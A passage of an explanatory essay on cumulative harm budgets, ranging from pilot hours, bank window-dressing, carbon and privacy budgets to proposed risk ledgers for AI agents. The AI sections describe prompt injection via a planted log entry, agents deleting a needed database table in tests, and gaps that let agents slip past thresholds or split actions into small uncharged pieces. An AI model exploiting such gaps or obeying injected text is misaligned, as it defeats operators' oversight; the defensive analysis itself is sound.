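Short and long windows serve different purposes, so regulators often use both. The limits on airline pilots' flying hours are a well-known example, since fatigue can build up within days or over months. US rules published in 2012 limit a pilot to 100 hours of flying in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days) and to 1,000 hours in any 365 consecutive days. With the 28-day limit alone, a pilot could fly 1,300 hours in 364 days. The European Union's rules of 2014 also allow 100 hours in any 28 days, but they combine a fixed cap of 900 hours per calendar year with a rolling limit of 1,000 hours in any 12 consecutive calendar months. The rolling limit restrains pilots who fly heavily on both sides of New Year. Rolling windows suit fatigue fairly well because pilots recover from it with rest.

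A permit for an Amazon data centre in Virginia shows how much each layer can contribute. Virginia DEQ (2023), the state's environmental regulator, allowed the company to install 96 permanent emergency diesel generators and two temporary ones. Each of the 92 largest may emit at most 47 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. No generator may run for more than 500 hours in any 12 months, and the 96 together may burn at most 677,875 gallons of fuel in any 365 days.

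The hourly limits control peak emissions but do almost nothing to control the yearly total. If all 96 generators ran at their hourly limits all year, they would emit about 19,100 tons of nitrogen oxides. The 500-hour limit reduces this to about 1,090 tons. The permit's yearly emission limit for these generators, which the regulator derived from the operating limits, is 91 tons. They would reach it in about 42 hours if they all ran at their hourly limits.

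The permit also uses two versions of the rolling calculation. Every day, the company adds up the fuel used over the last 365 days. It adds up running hours only once a month, over the last 12 calendar months, which takes less work but leaves a small gap. A generator could run for 500 hours at the end of one January and 500 more at the start of the next. Every 12-month total would be within the limit, yet some 365-day periods would contain 744 hours. With daily totals, this gap is at most about one day's running. The permit also requires an hour meter that nobody can reset, so the count continues from its previous total when a generator restarts.

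An operator of AI agents could combine limits of 30 units of harm in any day, 300 in any 30 days and 900 in any 365 days. The daily limit restricts the harm from a sudden failure, the 30-day limit restricts the harm from a bad month, and the yearly limit restricts slow accumulation. But there is still no lifetime limit. The agents can cause 900 units of permanent harm in the first 70 days, wait until the oldest units leave the yearly window, and bring the total past 1,000 on day 368. The limit on the longest window determines how much harm can build up in the long run, and the shorter limits only affect its timing.

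### Limits tested on a single date

All these rules count activity throughout the period. Some other limits are checked on one known date, which creates an incentive to look good on that date. The best evidence of this comes from banking.

The Basel Committee (2025), which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores large banks by how much damage their failure could do to the world's financial system. Banks above a cut-off score become global systemically important banks and must hold extra capital, which is shareholder funding that can absorb losses. The committee sorts these banks into buckets with fixed thresholds, and moving up a bucket raises the requirement by 0.5% to 1% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. For its 2025 assessment, the committee still used figures from the end of the previous financial year. A bank just above a threshold could therefore save money by shrinking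 briefly in late December, a practice known as window-dressing.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether banks do this because of the score. A year-end dip alone proves little, since business is slow over the holidays and several other rules also use year-end figures. They therefore compared banks close to a bucket threshold, which had the most to gain from a lower score, with banks further away. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 of the largest banks in 16 jurisdictions, starting well before the scoring rules took effect in 2016. If the rules caused the dips, year-end dips after 2016 should have grown more at banks near a threshold than at the others.

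The two groups of banks had behaved in broadly similar ways before the rules took effect, but they then diverged in over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that banks trade directly with one another and with clients. Naylor and colleagues attribute a year-end reduction of about €30 trillion to the rules, around 5% of the global total and about half of the year-end fall. The money at risk was far less, because these amounts are notional, the face values used to calculate payments. Still, the response is large for an indicator that makes up only 6.67% of a bank's score.

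The comparison is convincing because a holiday lull should affect both groups alike, and the result held when Naylor and colleagues allowed for differences in size, business model and location. They also found that banks near a threshold made larger cuts to their repos, short-term loans in which a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, but this result was less robust.

Earlier research reviewed by Naylor and colleagues suggests that the dips distort the scores. Garcia and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks faced lower capital requirements than they would have with figures from adjacent quarters, and that three of them stayed off the list as a result. The dips can also raise other banks' scores, because each bank is scored relative to the rest.

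#### Averages as a remedy

The obvious remedy is to measure more often. Suppose a bank shrinks by 20% for the five days around year-end. Its year-end figure falls by 20%, but its daily average for the year falls by only about 0.3%. To lower an average of month-end figures by 20%, it would have to shrink at the end of every month.

There is some direct evidence that daily averaging discourages banks from shrinking their positions just for reporting dates. Under a rule that limits how much banks may borrow relative to their capital, EU banks could use their positions at the end of each quarter, while some other countries required daily averages. Aldasoro and colleagues found in 2022 that EU banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

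The Basel Committee (2024) proposed scoring banks on average values over the year instead of year-end values. According to an analyst in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the committee asked for views on averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily figures, and preferred daily ones.

The Institute of International Finance, a trade association, denied that there was robust evidence of window-dressing and called the behaviour "perceived" (IIF, 2024). This is hard to accept for derivatives after the study of 70 banks, but it has more force for the indicators that Naylor and colleagues did not test. In a joint response, the trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA argued that frequent averages would in some cases require computer systems that banks could not build in the medium term, and in others would give supervisors no new information.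 Their example was Level 3 assets, which have no observable market price and which banks cannot easily trade just before a reporting date. That is a fair point, because frequent measurement helps only if a bank can change the figure quickly.

An average hides short peaks. If a bank doubled in size for one day, its average size for the year would rise by less than 0.3%. An operator who wants to know how bad things get at their worst would also need to record the highest level.

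The Basel Committee discussed the industry's comments on the proposal in November 2024 and was still taking stock of its work in May 2026. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window-dressing on 16 October 2026, two years and seven months after the proposal, together with a new consultation on the whole scoring method.

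## How a cumulative budget works

A cumulative budget, unlike a rolling window, keeps every charge in the count. The operator sets a total below the catastrophe threshold, and software goes through four steps before every action:

1. Estimate the charge for the proposed action.
2. Add it to all the charges since the activity began.
3. If the result is above the total, refuse the action or pass it to a person.
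4. Otherwise, record the charge and only then let the action go ahead.

The budget does not refill on a set date or after a period without charges. The software needs to store only one number, whereas a rolling window needs the time of each charge. Most operators will still want the full ledger for audits.

The software has to charge an action to the budget before the action starts. If it waited until the action was complete, a crash before the charge was recorded would leave the harm uncounted. Several agents could also check the ledger at the same instant, each find room for one more unit, and all use it. With fifty agents, the total could end up 49 units over the limit. Checking the ledger and recording the charge in one indivisible step prevents this. Because the charge comes first, the ledger also includes actions that later failed, which makes the limit slightly too strict.

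### What 800 units guarantee and cost

Suppose the operator sets a total budget of 800 units, below the threshold of 1,000. At 10 units a day, the agents use up the budget at the end of day 80. Permanent harm then stays at 800 units or less, no matter how many years pass or how unevenly the agents work.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the charges are. The gap of 200 units can cover either real harm up to 25% greater than the ledger shows (800 × 1.25 = 1,000) or an unrecorded accident of just under 200 units, but not both.

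The obvious drawback is that agents' work stops on day 80, except for actions that don't count against the budget, such as reading files. The budget also favours whoever uses it first. If routine jobs have used 790 units and a far more valuable job needs 15, the software refuses the valuable job, whereas a rolling window would only delay it.

Repairs can use up budget too, for example when restoring a damaged database means losing its newest records. An operator who lets the agents use all 800 units on ordinary work may have none left for repairs, so it makes sense to reserve perhaps 50 units for repairs and an orderly shutdown.

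Unlike a daily limit, a lifetime budget rewards restraint. Whatever the operator doesn't use remains available, so halving the harm per job doubles the number of jobs the budget allows. Unused daily allowance expires at midnight, so the operator gains nothing by staying well below a daily limit.

The budget is needlessly strict for harm that heals quickly. If 5% of the harm healed each day, only about 196 units would remain on day 80, but the budget would still stop the agents because it also counts the roughly 600 units that have healed. A lifetime total suits harm that is permanent, or that heals so slowly that most of it remains while the activity lasts.

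### The carbon budget

Carbon dioxide is close to that case, and climate scientists have worked out its budget in more detail than anyone has for other kinds of harm. A single running total works because a tonne emitted in 1950 and a tonne emitted today cause nearly the same long-term warming, though this similarity is not obvious from the physics.

Warming is nearly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions because several effects roughly cancel out. The heat that carbon dioxide traps depends on the logarithm of its concentration, so raising the concentration from 420 to 560 parts per million traps only about 71% as much extra heat as raising it from 280 to 420. This alone would make later emissions less harmful than earlier ones. But the oceans absorb a shrinking share of emissions as their surface water fills up with carbon, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. The deep ocean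 also draws less heat from the surface as it warms.

#### From a temperature to a number of tonnes

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculated how much carbon dioxide people could still emit from the start of 2026. For a limit of 1.5 °C above the level of 1850–1900, the central estimate goes as follows:

1. People had caused 1.24 °C of warming on average over 2016–2025, and other gases and particles will probably add 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide.
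2. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45 °C, so 0.16 °C corresponds to roughly 360 billion tonnes.
3. The 1.24 °C is an average over ten years, so the count starts in the middle of that decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025.
4. Feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion tonnes.

These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes, compared with the published result of 130 billion. The method also includes a term for future warming from past emissions, which the central calculation sets to zero.

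An error of 0.01 °C in the estimate of warming so far changes the remaining budget by about 22 billion tonnes, or half a year of emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that this sensitivity is how the estimated budget could stay at 130 billion tonnes after a year in which people emitted about 42 billion.

Because nobody knows exactly how much warming each tonne causes, the budget also depends on how sure we want to be of meeting the limit. The 0.45 °C is the middle estimate. An 83% chance of staying within the limit requires assuming a little over 0.6 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The table gives some of the budgets that Forster and colleagues published, in billions of tonnes.

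| Limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.7 °C | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 2.0 °C | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

These probabilities include only the uncertainty about warming per tonne. Depending on how far people cut other pollutants such as methane, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the central budget for 1.5 °C. When Forster and colleagues include more uncertainties, the budgets for a high chance of staying within low warming limits become negative. A negative budget means people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to get back to the limit. If emissions exceed the budget by a small amount, removal probably reverses the resulting warming fairly well, but in some models it works less well when the excess is large.

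The newest estimate, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published on 10 November 2026, puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current 43.3 billion a year. Estimates differ by method as well as by date. For the start of 2026, the Global Carbon Project estimated 170 billion tonnes, 40 billion more than Forster and colleagues.

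#### A budget that nobody enforces

Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by about 0.4% this year, but that total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land use, will reach a record high. Even if the total fell slightly, it would still use more than a quarter of the remaining budget.

The carbon budget has a threshold, a unit and a ledger, but it lacks the third of the four steps, refusal. No authority blocks emissions that exceed the budget. Without refusal, a cumulative budget can only show when the limit will be passed. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C of warming in 2100 under current policies, and 1.9 °C even if governments keep every pledge they have made.

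### The privacy budget

In data privacy, software enforces the budget, and a mathematical guarantee backs the total. Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Software adds random noise to each answer, so the answer hardly depends on whether a particular person's data is included.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the answer may depend on that person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains Ann's record and the other does not. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible answers,

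P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

So adding or removing Ann's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0, the answers reveal nothing about Ann. Suppose a snooper starts out 50% sure that her record is in the data. With ε = 0.1, an answer can raise that to at most 52.5%. With ε = 1 the maximum is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995%.

#### Why small losses add up

Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many patients have a certain disease, with ε = 0.1 for each query. The standard noise makes each answer wrong by 10 patients on average, so one answer reveals almost nothing about any one patient. But a researcher who asks the same question 100 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and get a result that is typically wrong by only about 1.1 patients. The series comes close to revealing the exact count even though every query obeys a strict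 limit.

Under the basic composition rule, the total loss from a series of queries is at most the sum of their individual losses. This is because the factors multiply, and multiplying powers of e adds the exponents, so e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. One hundred queries at 0.1 therefore have a combined loss of up to 10, which allows a result to be about 22,000 times as likely with Ann's record as without it.

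The rule holds even if the researcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. So, for privacy, separate disclosures cannot reveal more together than their sum suggests. Privacy is an unusually favourable case, because no such theorem covers stolen money or lost trust.

The sum can overstate the loss considerably. Ted notes in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that more advanced rules can give a tighter bound than simple addition. In the hospital example, one such rule reduces the bound from 10 to just under 6, but adds a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that the guarantee fails.

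#### Privacy filters

A privacy filter is the part of the software that enforces the budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and researchers have run queries with losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9. The filter blocks another query with a loss of 0.2, because that would bring the sum to 1.1, but it allows one with a loss of 0.1. That query uses up the budget, so the filter blocks every later query that would use the data.

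*Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) built such filters into the Chrome browser. The system aims to tell advertisers which ads lead to purchases without letting them follow individual people. The browser stores the ads a person has seen, divided into periods such as weeks, and keeps a separate budget for each advertiser and each period. When an advertiser asks for a report on a purchase, the browser deducts the privacy loss before releasing an encrypted report. If a period's budget is too low, the browser leaves out that period's ads. The advertiser cannot see how much budget remains, because the balance would reveal something about the person.

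*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each period has a budget of 1. Someone sees two ads for shoes in different periods and later buys a pair for $60. The report on the purchase uses 0.3 of the budget in each of those periods, leaving 0.7 in each. A period in which the person saw no relevant ads keeps its full budget. These budgets never refill for old data, but new data comes with a new budget. Some other designs renew their budgets daily.

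### An irreversibility budget for military agents

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposed a running total for AI agents in military use. The concern is that many minor tool calls, each properly authorised, can together commit a commander to something nobody can undo.

Every tool call, a, gets an irreversibility score ι(a) between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score reflects whether someone could reverse the change, how much the call affects, and how urgently the reversal would have to happen. After t calls, the agent has used

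I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When this sum reaches the budget the commander set for the mission, the agent must pause and ask a human for new authorisation. It must also show its planned tool calls and how much of the budget they would use. This helps because stopping an agent halfway through a plan can be worse than never letting it start.

A group of agents has a second budget for the sum of all their scores. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Each has a budget of 5.0, which would allow 40.0 in total, but the group's budget is only 25.0. If all eight are equally active, each has to stop at about 3.1. If five use their full budgets, the other three can do nothing irreversible without approval.

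Sahoo's rule has a small gap, because the sum includes only calls that the agent has already made. An agent at 4.9 is still under its limit and can make a call that scores 1, which takes it to 5.9. Including the proposed call's score in the sum would close this gap.

A larger problem is that no call can score more than 1, so a budget of 5.0 allows five completely irreversible actions, however large they are. Weapons release would need a separate rule for each use. The commander can also replenish the budget, so the limit forces a human decision at intervals but does not cap the mission's total impact.

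The proposal has not been tested in an experiment. The drone mission is an invented scenario, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. Nobody has shown that officers would score tool calls consistently, or that they would review the requests for approval rather than click through them.

### How large the total should be

The total of 800 units is based on a known threshold. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 500 to 1,500 units, as in the earlier example, the operator would have to set the total at 550 to keep the chance of catastrophe to 5%, or at 510 to keep it to 1%.

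Which chance is acceptable depends on what the work is worth. Let the work that one unit of harm makes possible have a value of 1, and let the catastrophe cost C, including all the future work it would prevent. Suppose the agents have caused H units, somewhere above 500, and nothing has happened. The threshold must then lie between H and 1,500, so the next unit crosses it with a probability of 1/(1,500 − H). Continuing is worthwhile only if the expected cost is below the value of the work:

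C/(1,500 − H) < 1, or H < 1,500 − C

If C is 700, the agents should stop at 800 units. If C is 1,000 or more, they should never go past 500 units. Most catastrophes are surely more than 1,000 times as bad as one unit of work is good, so the sensible total is at or below the lowest plausible threshold.

Under the formula, the risk from each further unit rises as units accumulate without a catastrophe. After 1,000 units, the next one carries a risk of 1 in 500, double the 1 in 1,000 at the start of the range, even though the operator may take the lack of a catastrophe as a sign that the limit was too cautious. This result depends on what the operator believes about the threshold. If the threshold might be enormously high, each unit without a catastrophe makes that more likely, and the risk from the next unit can fall.

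Adding a safety margin removes a larger share of the remaining budget when little of it is left. In the carbon figures, raising the chance of staying within the limit from 50% to 83% cuts the remaining budget by 34% for 2 °C and by 77% for 1.5 °C. The underlying uncertainty is the same, and measured from the middle of the last decade, the allowance falls by about 28% in both cases. The remaining budget for 1.5 °C shrinks more because people have already emitted most of that allowance. An operator who wants a wide safety margin should therefore choose it at the beginning.

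### Is a lifetime total arbitrary?

Critics of a fixed total can point to privacy, where the theory gives exact rules for adding losses but doesn't define an acceptable sum. Ted lists Apple features with values of ε from 2 to 16 per user per day, which correspond to a factor of about 7 at the low end and about 9 million at the high end. At LinkedIn, each query by a marketer has an ε of 0.15, but the cap for one month is 34.9. Some of the variation is harmless, since organisations protect different things and some of the methods give more privacy than the stated ε implies. Still, it seems unlikely that one principle produced all these totals.

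An operator who sets only a daily limit still accepts a lifetime total. A limit of 10 units a day allows about 18,250 units over five years, whether or not anyone has calculated that figure. A cumulative budget also does not have to be exact. If the threshold is 1,000, budgets of 600 and 900 both prevent the catastrophe, while any daily limit above zero eventually allows the total to pass 1,000. Uncertainty about the threshold is a much stronger objection when the operator cannot estimate it even to within a factor of ten. A budget then marks a point at which someone has to review the activity, but that point may come too late.

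Some evidence supports the complaint that budgets stop useful work. In tests by Tholoniat and colleagues for the paper *Cookie Monster*, an advertising system with one central budget for each advertiser used up that budget very early. Their own system made queries 1.16 to 2.88 times as accurate as a comparable version of Google's, mainly by deducting from each device's budget only for the data that device contributed. When a budget seems too small, the problem may therefore be that the system deducts more than it needs to.

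Early users need not crowd out later ones either. *Big Bird*, by Tholoniat and colleagues, deals with a budget that many websites share, which a hostile site could drain to harm its competitors. It gives sites quotas and lends unused capacity to requests that would otherwise fail. On data from the advertising company Criteo, well-chosen quotas kept the budget mostly useful to ordinary sites and protected them during an attack. An operator could likewise reserve part of the 800 units for later months or for especially valuable jobs.

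The operator can keep the budget from ever running out by letting the agents use at most 1% of what remains each day. They may cause 8 units of harm on the first day and about 4 a day after ten weeks, and the total never exceeds 800. After a year, however, only about 20 units remain and the daily allowance is 0.2, so the work can continue at its old volume only if each job does far less harm. A declining rate also makes a carbon budget last longer. At a constant 42 billion tonnes a year, 130 billion tonnes last about three years, while a steady decline to zero would stretch them to about six.

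## What each action is charged

A cumulative budget works only if its charges are accurate. If the charges count only half of the harm, the agents can cause 1,600 units of loss while the ledger shows 800. An operator needs a unit of charge that software can calculate before each action. The main candidates are the number of actions, the size of the loss and the probability of a catastrophe.

### Counting actions

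The simplest method charges 1 for every action of a certain kind, so the total is the number of actions. Counting requires no estimate of harm, and anyone can check the count against the logs. The judge in the Louisiana-Pacific case preferred hours of operation to tons of pollution for much the same reason.

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, use counts to protect AI agents from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. A planted log entry might, for example, lead an agent to restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for every restart, but together they keep the service offline. The system works in four steps:

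1. Software sorts past tasks into categories and records how many tool calls each harmless run made, how many of those changed data or contacted outsiders, and how many tokens (pieces of text that a language model reads or writes) it used. For each quantity, it sets a threshold at the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of the runs stayed within.
2. When a user makes a request, a language model picks the matching category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a recipient or a maximum payment.
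3. During the task, the software blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the category's list.
4. If a call would push a count past its threshold, the software holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, to avoid interrupting the agent constantly.

The fourth step makes the thresholds a much weaker limit than a budget. If the threshold starts at 10 data-changing calls, an agent that insists every time can make 1,000 of them after only 12 interruptions, because each interruption raises the threshold by half and 10 × 1.5¹² is about 1,297. The counts also cover only one task at a time, so a thousand tasks that each stay just under the thresholds can add up to great harm. And because one harmless run in 20 exceeds a 95th-percentile threshold, the three thresholds together should interrupt between 5% and 15% of ordinary runs.

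Du and colleagues tested the system on four collections of simulated attacks. The table shows percentages.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7 | 16.5 | 65.7 | 69.1 |
| AgentDyn | 53.7 | 1.4 | 55.1 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 62.5 | 0.0 | 58.2 | 76.9 |
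| ASB | 46.8 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 59.0 |

None of the 13 other defences compared beat RATION on both measures on any benchmark. When there was no attack, RATION lowered agents' task completion rate by at most 5 percentage points.

The count thresholds account for only a small part of the reduction in successful attacks. Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another. On AgentDyn, the user's stated rules for single actions reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%. Stated totals, such as a maximum number of emails, reduced them to 9.1%, and the list of permitted tools to 5.9%. The count thresholds then reduced them to 1.4%, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecom part of DTap, the thresholds prevented no further attacks. Running totals therefore seem to be a useful addition to rules on single actions, at least within one task, but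 the benchmarks do not test accumulation over months.

The number of calls is a poor measure of harm when actions differ greatly in size. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database are one call each, and a tool that accepts free-form commands can delete 10,000 records in a single call. Sahoo's irreversibility score has a similar problem because it is a weighted count that adds at most 1 per action, however much the action destroys. Counts also miss harm that involves no suspicious call. In one failure that Du and colleagues describe, an agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89 and then told the customer that it was $80.

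#### The JASON report

Du and colleagues trace their approach to a 2004 JASON report on access to classified documents. JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes the report's starting point, that the country can accept losing X secret and Y top secret documents a year. Neither number can be zero, because every operation carries some risk. The panel wanted agencies to share more information until the risk reached its "tolerable maximum (but no higher)".

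*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) summarises the plan in three phases. An organisation first measures the risk of each access, then caps the risk it will take with any one document, and finally caps the expected harm across the whole organisation. Each access is charged in units of harm. According to The Washington Times (2004), the panel considered it less risky to show someone a document once on a secure screen than to give them a paper copy, so the charge should depend on the method of access as well as the content.

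One objection is that nobody can measure such risks well. Molloy and colleagues reply that every system of permissions rests on guesses about risk, and that prices at least make the guesses explicit and limit their total. They add that the limit holds even if the estimates are inaccurate. However, it applies only to the total price, so the actual damage can exceed it if the estimates are too low.

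Like any per-period cap, the yearly allowance also has the defect that it resets even though earlier leaks are permanent. Risk-based access was little used in the following two decades. Du and colleagues suggest that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who act slowly and fear the consequences, but not for agents.

### Estimating losses

To charge for harm instead of actions, software has to turn an uncertain outcome into a number. One option is the expected loss, which multiplies each possible loss L by its probability p and adds the results:

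expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define the risk of an AI system as expected loss. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing 100 units and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is 4 units, so a budget of 800 allows 200 such actions. On average they lose 800 units, but if the losses are independent, there is a 28% chance that they total 1,000 units or more. An expected-loss charge works well for many tiny losses, which average out, but badly for a few large ones.

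#### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have long used measures that focus on bad outcomes, such as value at risk. Value at risk at 95% is the mildest loss among the worst 5% of cases, so it doesn't show how bad those cases can get. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, compare two €1,000 investments that both have a value at risk of €100, though one can never lose more than that and the other can lose any amount.

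A worse problem for a ledger is that the value at risk of two positions together can be larger than the sum of their separate values at risk. Acerbi and colleagues give an example with two bonds, each with a fair price of 98.9. Each bond has a 95% chance of repaying 100, a 2% chance of repaying 90, and a 3% chance of repaying 70. The issuers are rivals, and at most one can default.

| | Bond A | Bond B | Sum of the two | Both held together |
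|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk at 95% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 27.8 |
| Expected shortfall at 95% | 20.9 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 27.8 |

The worst 5% of cases for one bond consist of a 3% chance of losing 28.9 and a 2% chance of losing 8.9. Its value at risk is the smaller loss, 8.9. For someone who holds both bonds, the chance that one of them repays only 70 is 3% + 3% = 6%. That outcome fills the whole of the worst 5%, so the value at risk rises to 27.8.

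Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one bond, that is (3 × 28.9 + 2 × 8.9)/5 = 20.9. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, also write it as an average of values at risk:

expected shortfall = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(p) dp, for p from 0 to α

Here α is 5%, and VaR(p) is the smallest loss among the worst fraction p of cases. The expected shortfall of a combination is never larger than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. Acerbi and Tasche show why this matters with the example of a bank that has enough capital to cover each branch's value at risk but may still have too little for the bank as a whole. An operator who adds up value-at-risk charges could make the same mistake. Adding up expected shortfalls avoids it, though the total may be higher than necessary.

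The next table applies each method to the action with a 4% chance of losing 100 units.

| Method | Charge per action | Actions that 800 units allow |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 units | 200 |
| Value at risk at 95% | 0 units | No limit |
| Expected shortfall at 95% | 80 units | 10 |
| Largest possible loss | 100 units | 8 |

Under value at risk, the action is charged nothing, because the loss happens in fewer than 5% of cases. Charging the expected shortfall is much safer, but total losses can still exceed 800 units. If all ten actions share a hidden fault that has a 4% chance of striking, they lose 1,000 units together when it does. Only charging the largest possible loss guarantees a total of at most 800, and for many actions nobody can say what that loss is.

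Both bank measures need good estimates of rare events. Acerbi and colleagues warn that the error in a value-at-risk estimate can be so large that the figure is meaningless. Switching to a new model can also immediately lower every charge without changing the real risk, as happened at JPMorgan in 2012.

#### A toll on every action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance to set a charge, called a toll, for each tool call:

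toll = estimated extra loss compared with a safe default + safety margin

If an action's toll fits within the remaining budget, the software subtracts the toll and allows the action. Otherwise it carries out a safe default, which depends on the kind of action. Instead of deleting a table, it logs a proposal to delete it. Instead of paying a large refund, it drafts one for a person to approve. The software doesn't return the toll when nothing goes wrong.

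Chen proves that total losses stay within total tolls, with a chosen probability, if each toll is high enough. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence over 100 actions. Splitting the remaining 5% evenly allows each action a 0.05% chance of causing a loss larger than its toll. The chance that any of the 100 does so is then at most 5%. If none does, total losses can't exceed total tolls at any point.

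In a live test, three language models managed a real database. One task was to delete a table that looked unused but was still needed, which caused a loss of $1,350 when nothing stopped the agents. With a budget of 500, the system blocked the deletion in all 15 runs. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third deleted it in two of five.

The result at the low budget mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The toll for deleting the table was about 6,359, so a budget of 500 ruled out every deletion. The result doesn't show whether the tolls are accurate, and this one was nearly five times the actual loss. Chen has not yet tested whether tolls cover real losses as often as the proof requires.

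Another of Chen's tests is more relevant to slow accumulation. A $500 refund had a toll of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it. But ten $50 coupons gave away the same amount with no toll, because each was small enough to count as harmless. Chen's remedy adds up everything promised to one customer within a rolling window and sets the toll at 1.5 × (total − $50). It calculates the toll for the whole set before the agent issues any of the coupons. Otherwise, the first seven would still go through, because their combined toll is only 450.

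The remedy exempts $50 per customer in each window, so agents could send one $50 coupon to each of 1,000 customers and give away $50,000 without a charge. Any exemption for small actions creates this kind of gap, and so does rounding. In the earlier example, each of the 432,000 daily calls causes about 0.00002 units of loss. A ledger with two decimal places would record each call as zero and omit 10 units of loss a day.

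### Charging for the chance of a catastrophe

Sometimes a single event is the catastrophe, and the natural charge is then a probability. If every day carries the same independent chance p of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in n days is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A daily risk of 1 in 10,000 compounds to about 31% over ten years, or 3,650 days. To keep the ten-year risk to 1%, the operator has to hold the daily risk to about 1 in 365,000.

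Adding the daily risks gives 36.5%, which is somewhat too high. But adding probabilities never underestimates the total risk, even if the days are not independent, so it is safe to add them in a ledger.

#### Progressive Risk Vesting

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) bases a budget on this fact and calls the method Progressive Risk Vesting. It is meant for agents that create helper agents, which may create further helpers. An agent repairing an online service might create several helpers to find the fault and write a correction. Most of them work in a sandbox, an isolated copy in which they can't cause the catastrophe in question, so they use computing time but none of the risk budget. The software charges the budget only when it approves a helper's request to do something that could cause the catastrophe, such as installing new code on the live service.

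Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes a catastrophe, and let aᵢ be its charge. The method has two rules:

P(Hᵢ, given everything known before approval) ≤ aᵢ

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ

If both hold, the chance of any catastrophe is at most δ. With δ at 1% and a charge of 0.2% per installation, the agents can make at most five installations.

The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. Each separate chance is the action's average risk over all the situations in which the software might have approved it, and in every one of those situations the charge is at least as large as the risk. So the sum of the chances is no larger than the average sum of the charges. That sum never exceeds δ, so its average can't either. The argument works for any number of actions, regardless of how the agents choose them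 or whether one fault affects several.

The software charges each action before it happens, never refunds the charge, and charges again for a second attempt. A person's approval does not remove the charge. This is stricter than Sahoo's proposal, which lets a commander replenish the budget.

Charging only for approved actions, rather than for every helper, lets agents compare more options. Wang simulated a choice among candidate solutions with a budget of 5% and a charge of 1%. The agents could consider at most five candidates if every one was charged, but the best number was 14 if only the chosen one was. The average result was then 5.75% better, after subtracting the cost of the extra computing.

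#### When good estimates become wrong

The first rule is more demanding than it looks. Risk estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 0.2% of the actions with a stated risk of 0.2% go wrong. If half of the helpers' proposals carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 0.4%, a stated risk of 0.2% for every proposal is calibrated.

Now suppose the main agent passes on only the difficult cases for approval, which happen to be the risky ones. Each approved action has a 0.4% risk of catastrophe but is charged 0.2%. After five such actions, the ledger shows 1%, while the real chance of a catastrophe is about 2%. With several layers of helpers, this filtering can happen at every layer. Wang proposes calibrating and checking the estimates on the actions that reach approval in actual use.

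Very small risks are also hard to verify. An operator relying on testing needs about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 1 in 10,000. Wang proves what follows from valid charges but doesn't show how to obtain them. The supporting experiments are all synthetic.

#### Three regimes

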